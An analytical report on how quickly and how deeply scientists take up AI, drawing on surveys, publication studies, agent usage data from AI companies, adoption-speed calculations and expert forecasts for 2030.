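Scientists at prestigious universities seem to use AI less in their writing. Siler found more signs of language models in articles from lower-ranked institutions than in those from elite ones, and Gross and colleagues found the same pattern for doctoral programmes. Liu and colleagues found a smaller rise in such signs at the top 100 universities for life sciences than at all others.

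Liu and colleagues suggest that elite universities already offer their staff help with writing, which would make a chatbot less useful to them. This is plausible, and it fits their finding that papers from top universities in non-English-speaking countries showed about the same rise as papers from lower-ranked institutions in English-speaking ones.

This ranking applies to writing and could easily reverse when scientists use AI as a research instrument, because large models require equipment. A Russian linguist said that training a neural network took her team between five days and two weeks on their own computers, but two hours on powerful servers. Trišović and colleagues name cost and technical difficulty as a plausible reason scientists use the largest models so little.

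Uptake also varies by publisher. Siler finds more AI-influenced writing at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors. Kobak and colleagues' lower bound on AI-assisted writing in 2024 ranged from under 5 percent to over 30 percent across fields, countries and journals. A publisher's figure partly reflects who submits to it, so these differences needn't mean that some publishers encourage AI or that others reject papers written with it.

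### Age and gender

In the HSE survey, 83 to 86 percent of scientists aged 45 to 69 used AI, only slightly below the share among younger scientists. Younger scientists more often use generative AI for code, while older ones more often use it for translation and presentations.

Surveys may exaggerate how much the use of AI in research varies with age, because senior scientists delegate work. One Russian laboratory head said he rarely uses AI himself because his students use it for him. A survey would count him as an occasional user, even though much of his laboratory's work might depend on AI.

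Liu and colleagues' results suggest that whoever has to write the English text turns to AI, however senior they are. When papers were grouped by corresponding author, who usually supervises, machine-written text rose clearly more for scientists with under 15 years of publications than for more senior ones. When papers were grouped by first author, who usually writes the draft, the gap was far smaller, at only 0.2 percentage points in non-English-speaking countries.

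Women report using AI less than men do. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition found this gap in its German survey and concluded that differences in familiarity with AI tools explain most of it. Lower ability and more negative beliefs about AI did not account for it. Women who had started using the tools found them as helpful as men did.

The result explains less than it seems to, because people become familiar with a tool largely by using it, so familiarity is close to another measure of use. It remains unclear why fewer women had started. Still, if women who try the tools find them equally helpful, the gap may shrink as more of them start.

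### Reasons scientists give

Few surveys have asked non-users alone why they don't use AI. The German survey asked researchers for their top two reasons for limited use. No single reason dominated, and the most common were legal uncertainty (17.6 percent), lack of knowledge (17.4 percent) and a shortage of suitable tools (16.6 percent). Legal uncertainty mattered most to researchers with a lot of administrative work, such as managing staff.

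Стрельцова and colleagues cite figures from the European Union's statistical office on scientific organisations that don't use AI. Of these organisations, 15.9 percent worried about data privacy, 15.4 percent lacked expertise, and 14.7 percent found the legal consequences unclear. These are the main barriers in the data, but they add up to 46 percent, so at least 54 percent of the organisations gave none of these reasons. Many of those may never have seriously considered AI.

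Interviews with Russian scientists point more to problems with the tools themselves. Стрельцова and colleagues identify dissatisfaction with results as the main barrier to heavier use, with limited access about equally important. Scientists complained of poor text and of errors that took time to find. An economist said her institute couldn't pay for foreign chatbots because of sanctions, and she saw no need to pay for one herself. Several scientists lacked time, data or a colleague who understood both AI and their subject.

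These interviews probably underrepresent people who don't use AI at all. The team sent almost 400 personal invitations, and many who declined said they had no experience with AI or didn't feel expert enough.

In the Sapio survey, only 27 percent of scientists said that public generative AI tools met their scientific needs very well, and 15 percent called them poorly suited to scientific work. More than half found them useful for some tasks but not others. Sapio has a commercial interest in this result because it wants to sell scientists an alternative, but the mixed responses resemble those of the Russian respondents.

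### Limits of the tools or limits of institutions?

One can sort these reasons by whether a much better tool would remove the obstacle on its own, and whether a change in rules, funding or organisation would do so without any change in the tool.

| Reason | Would a better tool remove it? | Would institutional change remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and poor text | Yes | No |
| Legal uncertainty | No | Yes |
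| Employers' bans and blocked payments | No | Yes |
| Short grants, little time to reorganise | Mostly no | Yes |
| Lack of skill | Partly | Partly |
| Privacy | Partly | Partly |
| Cost | Partly | Partly |
| Too little data | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Preference for doing the work oneself | No | No |

Only the first reason is clearly a limit of the tools, though it can be a serious one. The next three are limits of institutions. A Russian mathematician gave an example of the last of these. He said his faculty could not drop its current work to build an AI system for solving mathematical problems because everyone had papers to write and grants to report on. In his view, only very famous mathematicians with nothing left to lose could take on such a project.

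Formal rules can hold scientists back less than they appear to. In early 2024, according to Buntz, 65 percent of the 20 largest drug companies had banned their staff from using ChatGPT. Some companies have since adopted the technology, and Pfizer has built its own version of GPT. In the Sapio survey, 45 percent of scientists used public AI tools for work through personal accounts. Journal policies seem to restrain authors no better, as the earlier comparison of journals with and without them showed. Yi Bu, who helped carry out that comparison, says researchers are "voting with their keyboards" (Bradford, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*).

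Unconnected laboratory instruments are a less visible barrier, and may be harder to get around because a personal chatbot account can't fix them. Buntz also cites a survey of drug-industry professionals commissioned by the software company Benchling. Nearly half of the organisations had connected fewer than 60% of their instruments to software that captures the data. They blamed missing standards for data formats and a lack of staff to write the connections.

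Lack of skill is difficult to classify. The German survey showed researchers a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked them to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. Only 21 percent succeeded, and those with training did much better, which suggests that employers could help by offering courses. But a prompt also counted as successful if the model suggested uploading the picture. With a tool that accepts pictures, a researcher could upload it straight away and would barely need the skill.

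Privacy and cost raise the same difficulty. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company might run a good enough model on its own computers, if one exists, or negotiate a contract that protects the records. A Russian medical researcher said that each of his laboratory's four graphics cards had cost a million roubles, and that sanctions had made such cards expensive and slow to arrive. More efficient models would help him, and so would a larger budget or an end to the sanctions.

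Data is sometimes missing for institutional reasons. Russian law treats genomic data as highly personal, and many institutes can't provide the secure servers it requires. In other cases, there is little data to collect, because a region has a limited number of archaeological sites or a rare disease has few patients. Neither a grant nor a change in the law will produce more sites, though better models may learn more from few examples.

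Most answers in the German and European surveys fall into the mixed group. Of the three leading reasons in each, only legal uncertainty is clearly institutional. Even the lack of "suitable tools" that German researchers reported could mean either that nobody has built them or that their employers haven't bought them.

Finally, some scientists prefer to work without AI. The same mathematician said he likes to think for himself or with colleagues. The astrophysicist whose group used machine learning to find galaxies insists on writing his own papers because he wants to pass on what he has found. Better tools wouldn't necessarily change their minds. Scientists who see no need for AI are harder to judge, because AI may have nothing to offer their work, or they may not have looked at it since an early version disappointed them.

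## What do scientists use AI for, and how far have agents spread?

The most detailed record of how scientists use AI comes from OpenAI, which sells AI tools. The company gives academics free access to its best models through a plan called ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than 580,000 scientific messages from 1,819 of the plan's members in *Science at the Frontier*. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average member's messages.

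智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary by a Chinese technology outlet, attributes 28 percent of scientists' AI use to reading and learning and 27 percent to writing and communication. Coding, data analysis, developing ideas and everything else make up the remaining 45 percent. The figures include messages to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again with little human direction.

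### How OpenAI sorted the messages

To protect the scientists' privacy, OpenAI had a program sort the messages by research activity. The research team saw only the resulting categories, not the messages or ChatGPT's answers, so no human could check the program's work. Outside researchers objected to this in *Nature*'s report on the study (summarised in 许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*).

The 28 percent is an average of each scientist's own percentage. If one scientist sends 990 messages, all about code, and another sends ten, all about a manuscript, code's average share is 50 percent, even though it accounts for 99 percent of the messages. The average is the better guide to a typical scientist, but it doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users do.

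These scientists were unusually keen on AI. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants had to belong to a university with high research activity and explain what they wanted to use the tools for. Those who got in could invite up to four colleagues. Of the 251 members who also answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. In the *Nature* poll, only 23 percent of scientists thought AI was having a positive effect on research. The gap is probably too wide to be explained by the first question being about the future and the second about the present.

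They were also heavy users. The average member sent about 320 messages. OpenAI launched the plan in July 2026 and the study is dated November 6, so that is at least 17 a week if all the messages came through the plan. OpenAI says that 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics and send 8.4 million messages, or about 6.5 each. (This comparison is rough, partly because the second figure may be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported the same two numbers in January, and OpenAI repeated them in July.)

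OpenAI has an interest in the results. Shan and Chatterji work there, Liao is a paid contractor, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed. But the company would presumably rather report that scientists hand over their experiments to AI, so the main finding, that they mostly want help with reading and writing, is more believable than the 98 percent figure. The sample is also biased toward enthusiasts with free access to the best models. If even they send most of their messages about reading and writing, scientists with less interest and worse tools probably don't use AI much more deeply.

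### A message can stand for a minute or a day

Shares of messages can understate how deeply scientists use AI, because a question about a comma counts as much as a request to analyse a dataset. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need to do the tasks scientists requested between June 21 and July 20, 2026. Tasks that would take four hours or more made up nearly 7 percent of requests from the top fifth of AI users in each field, compared with 3.5 percent from other researchers.

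These small percentages can represent a lot of work. Suppose a heavy user makes 100 requests, of which seven would take a person four hours each and the other 93 would take 15 minutes each (an invented figure).

- Long requests: 7 × 4 hours = 28 hours.
- Short requests: 93 × 0.25 hours = about 23 hours.

The long requests would then make up more than half of the work the scientist handed over. For other researchers, the share would be a little over a third by the same calculation. These estimates cover what scientists asked the AI to do, so they don't show whether it did the work well.

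Liao and colleagues found that scientists went back to the AI for clarification, checking or a revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. The other two thirds of the answers weren't necessarily good. A scientist may close the window after getting a useless answer, or check a useful one somewhere else.

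### Who comes up with the ideas?

According to the web page for OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, 68 percent of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The figure counts everyone who sent at least three messages for that purpose during the study, and three messages is about 1 percent of what the average member sent.

The threshold is so low that sorting errors could greatly affect the result. Suppose the program mistook 1 in 100 messages about other things for messages about ideas. A scientist who sent 320 messages, none about ideas, would have roughly a 60 percent chance of reaching the threshold by mistake. The real error rate may be far lower, but without knowing it, readers can't rely on the 68 percent figure.

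In about 35 percent of their messages to ChatGPT about ideas, scientists asked for help with a specific question of their own, and in 36 percent they asked it to refine an idea they already had. In 23 percent they asked it to propose research questions. The program that sorted the messages couldn't classify the rest. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked for proposals while still exploring a direction, but usually brought their own question or idea once they were developing something specific.

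So most of these scientists argued with ChatGPT as they would with a colleague, which is fairly deep use even if it accounts for few messages. The effect on their research is unclear. Liao told *Nature* that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas make it into the final paper. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worried that scientists who take ideas from AI may all end up working on the same popular topics.

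The study also found that more than a quarter of the scientists had used AI to assess manuscripts. Many journals restrict or ban the use of AI in peer review. Since nobody read the messages, it is hard to know how many of these scientists were reviewing for a journal rather than looking over a colleague's draft.

### Where surveys find more coding

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), the full report on the survey of 1,260 social scientists mentioned earlier, instead found that the most common use was writing code to analyse data. Among AI users, 97 percent of those who used coding agents and 77 percent of the rest had AI write code. Editing prose came second, followed by advice on methods (the closest of these uses to designing a study) and background on earlier research. Only a third of AI users had ever had it draft prose.

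Differences in method and field help reconcile the two studies. A social scientist who asks for one script a month and help with ten paragraphs a week will tick both boxes in a survey, but nearly all of their messages will be about writing. Anthropic surveyed quantitative social scientists, who write a lot of analysis code, while OpenAI's study covered the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science. Zhicheng Lin, who studies science itself at Yonsei University in South Korea, thought the scientists in OpenAI's study still used AI relatively little for data and software, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). He was surprised that they focused on working faster and developing more ideas instead of making their results more accurate.

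In the HSE survey, translation seems to be more common than coding, and many of the researchers Elsevier surveyed use AI to find and summarise studies. Scientists are also changing how they search. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published more than 258,000 queries that researchers had typed into its AI tools for scientific literature. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) reports that these queries were seven times as long as traditional searches and that researchers used tricks they had learned from general chatbots. Researchers who search this way leave some of the judgement about which studies matter to the tool, because it now summarises papers as well as listing them.

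### Specialised tools come on top of chatbots

In the HSE survey results given earlier, 84 percent of respondents used generative AI, 27 percent used specialised tools and 85 percent used either. About 26 percent therefore used both (84 + 27 − 85), which means that almost all the Russian scientists who used a specialised tool also used generative AI.

This fits what Codreanu and colleagues found when they compared 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's language model, with an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models. Scientists used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, while the specialised models made predictions within one field, generated data or classified it. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds complement each other. For example, a biologist might use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, then ask a language model for a script to compare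 it with 500 others.

The 27 percent is arguably a better measure of how deeply scientists use AI than the 84 percent, because few people use a protein or image model without doing research with it. But the specialised tools in a survey can include anything from AlphaFold to an app that identifies plants, so the 27 percent will still include some people who use AI only lightly.

### Fewer co-authors on each task

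Scientists who give part of their research to AI may need less help from one another. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) looks for this effect in 117,211 papers published in the journal *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. The papers list what each author did, using 14 standard roles such as software, formal analysis and supervision.

After the release of ChatGPT, fewer authors took part in each task than expected from the earlier trend. The drop was clearest for conceiving the study, carrying it out and writing it up. Individual authors also covered a narrower range of tasks and overlapped less with their colleagues. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that a scientist with a language model can do alone what used to take two people.

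They did not observe which teams used a language model, so anything else that changed after 2022 could have contributed. Their explanation is more plausible because the changes were concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before, while teams of long-standing collaborators changed much less. If *PLOS ONE* authors had only started filling in the form differently, old and new teams should have changed alike. But new teams may differ in other ways, such as having younger members.

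The result is one of the few signs that language models have changed how scientists organise their work, but it comes from a single journal.

### How many scientists use agents?

Chatbots answer one request at a time, so the scientist decides each next step. With an agent, a scientist can hand over a dataset and a question and come back to a finished analysis. Far fewer scientists use AI this way. In Anthropic's survey, 81 percent of respondents had used generative AI in their research, but only 20 percent used coding agents.

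The contrast somewhat understates agent use, because Anthropic asked whether people had ever used AI but whether they used agents regularly, meaning more than once a week. It also counted only agents that run in the command line, where programmers type instructions to the computer, and left out people who used agents only through ordinary desktop apps. On the other hand, Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts, which would attract people curious about agents. Anthropic says the respondents resembled an earlier group that had received a more general invitation, but still expects them to be heavier users than the people who didn't reply.

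Thirty-nine percent of economists and 25 percent of political scientists used agents, compared with only 4 to 6 percent of researchers in education, communication and public health. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

The previous section noted that writing from elite universities shows fewer signs of AI. In this survey, though, researchers at top universities were 40 percent more likely than others to use coding agents, so the ranking seems to reverse when AI is used for research rather than writing. The gender gap may also be harder to close than the German survey suggested. Respondents with typically male names were over twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, and the gap was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI.

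In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Charles Yang (2026) of Renaissance Philanthropy identified users of the coding agent without a survey, because Claude Code lists itself as a co-author by default when it saves a change to a program. Starting from profiles in ORCID, a registry of researchers, Yang found 15,933 scientists with recent publications and an active account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. By February 2026, 331 of them (2.1 percent) had saved changes made with Claude Code.

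In Anthropic's survey, 86 percent of agent users used Claude Code. They made up about 17 percent of the whole sample, eight times Yang's figure. Even among economists and social scientists, Yang found at most 3.4 percent. His count misses anyone who keeps their code private or switches the label off, while the survey over-represents people who wanted a Claude account. The true share for early 2026 was probably in between, but neither method narrows it down much. Both samples also consist largely of people who write code, so agent use must have been lower among scientists as a whole than among those who code.

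Yang and Anthropic also disagree about seniority. In Yang's data, scientists three to ten years past their first publication used Claude Code less than both beginners and established scientists, perhaps because they avoid risks while working towards a permanent post. The data include only 331 users across all career stages, so this pattern could easily be noise.

These figures are already dated. The survey took place about two months after Claude Code began to attract wide attention. Since then, Anthropic has released Claude Science, which packages the tools scientists use into one agent. Mackenzie reports in *The Scientist* that scientists praised many of its features but found its reasoning lacking. OpenAI's free plan for academics also includes Codex. Extrapolating from the growth he observed, Yang estimates that Claude Code use among the scientists he studied would rise from 2 percent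 to about 10 percent by the end of 2026, but growth rates measured on a few hundred early users rarely hold for long.

### Inside the AI companies

The people who build AI use agents far more than other scientists do. Their employers publish the following figures about themselves.

| Company | What the figure measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
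| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday in the research organisation | Below 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, and the second from a post the company published in September. "Merged" code is code that has become part of the company's software. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to estimate how much work falls in that category. The two rows are consistent because an engineer can decide what to build and how to test it while Claude writes every line.

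The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports OpenAI's figure, which counts every eight hours of agent running time as one workday. A researcher who leaves three agents running from nine to five therefore produces three agent workdays, regardless of the quality of the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' work.

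One of OpenAI's other figures allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's survey of social scientists, though none of these measures matches the survey's question. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. It would be hard to use that much without using an agent more than once a week, so at least half of OpenAI's researchers, and probably many more, would have counted as agent users in the survey, compared with one in five of the social scientists.

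Cost may be one reason for the gap. Over 220 working days, that $600 a day comes to $132,000 per researcher, far more than most university laboratories could pay. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, and its researchers don't pay them personally. They also do most of their experiments on computers, where an agent can run the whole experiment by itself. In a chemistry laboratory, an agent would need a person to do the physical work.

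AI use is uneven even at OpenAI, where the top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, over ten times the median. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people seem comfortable directing many agents, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. OpenAI's researchers have some of the best access in the world to the tools and to colleagues who understand them, so some of the hesitation that surveys find among other scientists may have little to do with access.

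In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by its own measurements. The Rundown AI describes a system that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that last several days, which is a little less than the name suggests. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's charts of success rates also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can inflate the rates. If 50 tasks out of 100 succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were unclear, such a chart would show a success rate of 71 percent.

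OpenAI notes in its report *Research acceleration* that the number of experiments per researcher rose along with the use of Codex, reaching a record in August. The company also had more computing power by then, so it is difficult to tell how many of the extra experiments came from agents. OpenAI says such numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the tasks that resist automation take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the new bottleneck. For now, these tasks include setting research priorities, which the company says people still do.

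## Is the uptake slow?

Scientists outside the AI companies delegate much less of their research to AI than OpenAI's staff do. This could be because they are slow to adopt it or because the technology is new. Telling whether uptake is slow requires measuring how fast use is growing and comparing that rate with a benchmark.

### A measure of speed

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, so simple measures of speed are misleading. The gain in percentage points looks small while a technology is rare, even if its users double every year, and percentage growth looks low once it is common, because a share of 60 percent can't double.

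The logistic curve that described the spread of AlphaFold gets round this. With a ceiling of 100 percent and *p* as the share of adopters, its formula is:

growth in *p* per year = r × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The constant r sets the speed of the whole curve, early and late. To find it from data, one converts each share into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by exactly r every year. This is because a small change in *p* changes the log-odds by that amount divided by *p* × (1 − *p*), and dividing the growth formula by the same quantity leaves r. A rise from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.81 to the log-odds, the same as a rise from 80 to 90 percent. Going from 10 to 90 percent adds 4.4, which takes 4.4 years at a speed of 1 and 44 years at a speed of 0.1.

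Two of the series described earlier give very different speeds:

- **Writing:** Siler estimated that language models influenced 12 percent of articles in 2023 and 57 percent in 2025. The log-odds rose from −1.99 to 0.28, or 1.14 a year.
- **Research methods:** Trišović and colleagues found that 0.06 percent of papers used or customised a foundation model in 2016 and 1.5 percent in 2024. The log-odds rose from −7.42 to −4.18, or 0.40 a year.

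At these rates, language models would go from 10 to 90 percent of papers in about four years, and foundation models in about eleven.

Other data support the high speed for writing. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for biomedical papers are mostly higher than Siler's, except for abstracts, where they are lower. But their speeds over the same two years are similar to Siler's, at 1.22 for abstracts and 1.33 for full papers. The share of researchers who told Elsevier they had used AI for work rose from 37 to 58 percent in a year, a speed of 0.85.

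The speed of uptake for writing has not been constant, though. With Siler's figure of 36 percent for 2024, the log-odds rose by 1.42 in the first year and by 0.86 in the second. Either uptake is slowing, or its ceiling is below 100 percent.

### How the ceiling changes the answer

If only a fraction *K* of papers will ever use the tool, the formula for the log-odds becomes ln(*p* / (*K* − *p*)). This greatly changes the result for Siler's series, where adoption is already high. A ceiling of 80 percent raises the speed from 1.14 to 1.32, and a ceiling of 60 percent raises it to 2.17.

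With a ceiling of about 66 percent, the speed would be the same in both years, at 1.69. This match is weak evidence for such a ceiling, because you can often fit a logistic curve perfectly to three points by choosing *K*. Holzwarth and colleagues also found signs of language models in 77 percent of full biomedical papers in 2025, which is already above 66 percent.

For foundation models, the ceiling hardly affects the speed, but it greatly affects how much growth is left.

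| Assumed ceiling | Speed, 2016–2024 | When papers would reach half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of papers | 0.40 | 2034 |
| 10% of papers | 0.42 | 2028 |
| 3% of papers | 0.49 | 2024 |

The same eight years of data could mean that foundation models have barely begun to spread or that they are already halfway to their final level of use. That level seems likely to be below 100 percent, since a historian of medieval law or a doctor describing one patient may never need a foundation model, but it is hard to estimate more precisely from the data.

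### Why the two speeds are hard to compare

Scientists probably do take up AI faster for writing than for research, but the estimate that they do so almost three times as fast compares two series that measure different things. Siler counts articles in which a language model changed only some of the wording, while Trišović and colleagues count models that authors applied in their research. Siler's series also begins just after the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could use at once. The other begins in 2016 with image-recognition models, which took some programming skill to use.

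The speed is also sensitive to small errors in very small shares. If the true share for 2016 were 0.03 percent instead of 0.06 percent, the speed would be 0.49 instead of 0.40.

Adoption was also slower than the average of 0.40 in many fields. Trišović and colleagues give growth rates for the three years to 2023 in fields with enough data. Outside chemistry, biology and psychology, the number of papers using a foundation model without modifying it grew by at most 29 percent a year, which for shares this small is a speed of about 0.25. The use of vision models, still the most common kind, grew by only 8.3 percent a year, compared with 35 percent for language models. But by 2024, adoption had reached at least 1 percent of papers in 17 of the 23 fields.

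### Electric motors, older AI and microscopes

The electrification of factories, the standard example of slow diffusion, gives a useful comparison.

| What spread | Period | Share | Rise in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in writing, Siler | 2023–2025 | 12% to 57% | 1.14 |
| AI tools among researchers, Elsevier | 2024–2025 | 37% to 58% | 0.85 |
| Foundation models in papers, Trišović and colleagues | 2016–2024 | 0.06% to 1.5% | 0.40 |
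| Electric motors in factories | 1900–1929 | under 5% to 78% | roughly 0.15 |

Even foundation models have spread more than twice as fast as electric motors did. The comparison covers only adoption, since a laboratory can run an image classifier without the reorganisation that motors required.

AI methods also spread through science much more slowly in the past than they do now. Hao and colleagues report that the share of papers using AI rose about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025, with the other four natural sciences in between. Averaged over those 45 years, the speed was only 0.05 to 0.09 a year. The share of researchers who use AI in their papers rose faster, 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics, but that is still only 0.11 to 0.13 a year. Growth sped up with each generation of methods, from classical machine learning to deep learning to generative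 AI.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) found the same acceleration in a larger study, *When AI Meets Science*, which analysed 227 million scholarly works published since 1960. They had a language model pick out the sentences in each abstract that describe methods, then classify the methods as AI or not. They counted only works that report a method, which leaves out essays and much theoretical work. In the physical sciences and engineering, including computer science, AI accounted for about 1 percent of these works by the 1990s and 10.7 percent in 2024. The average speed was under 0.1 a year, but most of the growth came after 2015. In the other domains, growth took off around 2016. In the last few years of the data, growth was exponential in nearly all of the 46 fields. The exceptions were mathematics and, to a lesser extent, energy.

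AI is still uncommon in published methods compared with established instruments. Trišović and colleagues cite estimates that 36 percent of biomedical studies use microscopy and that 8 to 11 percent of computational science papers rely on supercomputers. They conclude that foundation models could spread much further if they turn out to be as important as these tools.

The 1.5 percent for foundation models is a share of all papers, including those in law and history, while the 36 percent for microscopes is a share of biomedical papers only. In computer science, 19 percent of papers already adopt a foundation model, which is more than the share of computational papers that rely on supercomputers. Biologists have had centuries to take up the microscope, so the 36 percent doesn't measure how fast it spread.

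The microscope figure is more useful as a rough guide to the ceiling on adoption. If an instrument as basic as the microscope appears in only about a third of studies in the fields that suit it best, a ceiling of 100 percent for foundation models looks very generous. If the ceiling were 36 percent, foundation models would reach half of it around 2032. AI is more versatile than a microscope, so its ceiling could be higher.

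### Scientists and other workers

Scientists don't seem to lag behind other desk workers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), cites a survey of how much all American workers use generative AI. The survey put the share of US working hours assisted by generative AI at between 1.6 and 6.6 percent in November 2024, and the paper uses the midpoint, 4.1 percent.

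In the survey on the Austrian agriculture ministry's website, the median researcher used AI for about one hour a week. That is 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week, which is within the American range. The comparison is loose because the American figure is an average, and a few heavy users raise an average more than a median. But it suggests that universities are not much slower than other workplaces to adopt AI. If people in other workplaces also use the tools for only a small part of the week, grants, peer review and tenure probably don't fully explain why researchers use them so little.

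### What experts expected

People can also call uptake slow because it falls short of a forecast. Most forecasts of AI in science are too vague to test, but FRI has collected some precise ones. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers for predictions. It also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, also co-wrote the working paper.

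LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. One question asked what percentage of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be AI-engaged in 2030, as measured by Duede and colleagues, who searched abstracts for AI vocabulary. These fields started much lower than the 9 percent for all papers, which includes computer science.

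| Field | 2022 | Median expert, 2030 | Middle half of experts | Median member of the public | Speed the median expert expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 3% | 25% | 15–50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Materials science | 2% | 30% | 15–60% | 20% | 0.38 |
| Medicine | 3% | 30% | 20–50% | 24% | 0.33 |

LEAP summarises the expert forecast as a tenfold rise, from 3 percent to about 30, which is a speed of 0.33. The public's average forecast of about 21 percent implies 0.27. LEAP describes the experts' forecast as annual growth roughly five times as fast as between 1985 and 2022. This comparison makes the forecast sound bolder than it is, because much of the earlier growth came after 2015. The forecast acceleration is much smaller when compared with only the last few years before 2022.

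The experts disagreed widely. The lowest tenth expected less than 10 percent of papers to be AI-engaged in 2030, and the highest tenth expected more than 70 percent. Those percentages correspond to speeds of about 0.16 and 0.54. A result of 25 percent would be slower than some experts expected and faster than others did, so "slower than experts expected" can only mean slower than the median forecast.

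They did not expect science to be unusually slow. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030. A rise from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to that level implies a speed of about 0.27. FRI had shown them an older baseline of 2 percent, and starting from there, the same forecast implies a speed of about 0.4. The speed they expected in the three sciences falls between these two speeds.

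The panel is an imperfect yardstick because its members are experts on AI, economics and policy, and some may know little about how a materials scientist spends the day.

### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters who gave high estimates pointed to recent growth and expected AI to become an ordinary research tool because of specialised models, agents and scientists who know how to use them. In physics, they expected it to spread through data-rich areas such as astrophysics and particle physics. Materials scientists search through huge numbers of combinations of elements, which suits AI, and industry will pay for faster discoveries. In medicine, forecasters noted that AI already reads scans and could analyse hospitals' vast stores of electronic records.

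Some of the low forecasts were based on institutional obstacles. Older researchers might resist AI, few people know both AI and the scientific field, and rules on privacy and validation could slow its adoption in medicine.

Other low forecasts reflected doubts about the tools more than about institutions. Some panelists doubted that AI would become reliable enough, or thought that scientists would avoid a model whose reasoning they couldn't inspect. One argued that AI is much less useful for theoretical physics. Another noted that many medical papers are observational studies that look for causes, and that existing statistical methods work better for these. If the share in 2030 is low for these reasons, it will be evidence about the tools more than about how fast institutions change.

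### Will abstracts stop mentioning AI?

Many of the low forecasts also reflected a concern that the study would undercount AI use. According to LEAP, these forecasters thought "AI will become so prevalent that its use will be assumed", as scientists already assume the use of computers. Suppose that 60 percent of physics papers use AI in 2030 but only a third of those mention it in the abstract. The study would find 20 percent, and adoption in physics would appear to be below the experts' forecast when it was actually far above it.

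Forecasters with high estimates replied that publishers increasingly require authors to disclose their use of AI. This reply is weak because few authors comply, and those who do usually put the statement in the body of the paper, where a search of abstracts will not find it.

Castro-Torres and colleagues give a better answer by comparing the abstracts of almost 348,000 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* with those papers' methods sections.

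| Papers classified as using AI methods | Up to 2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| From the abstract | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| From the full text | 5.6% | 12.4% |

Before 2020, about one AI paper could be identified from its abstract for every five found in the full texts. Afterwards, the ratio was more than one for every three. Scientists who used AI had apparently become more likely to say so in the abstract, the opposite of what the forecasters feared. Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that scientists now describe AI methods in more standard terms, which are easier to recognise. AI has also become fashionable, which gives scientists another reason to mention it.

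The comparison covers only one journal, and the researchers did not check how often their full-text search wrongly counted a paper as using AI. It also ends in 2024, while the forecasters are worried about a time when AI is much more common. Still, up to 2024, studies based on abstracts probably understated how much scientists used AI and overstated how fast that use was growing. The log-odds rose by 1.47 between the two periods in the abstracts but by only 0.87 in the full texts.

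### Is the share on course for 30 percent?

The question will have an official answer in 2031. If nobody publishes an updated version of the study by January 31 of that year, FRI will repeat it or commission someone else to. The list of AI terms is not public, according to Murphy and colleagues, so another team may have to rebuild it. The vocabulary has changed a lot since 2022, and a list that includes "ChatGPT" could give a much higher figure than one that doesn't. The study also counts papers that only discuss AI, so an article about medical students cheating with chatbots would raise the figure for medicine.

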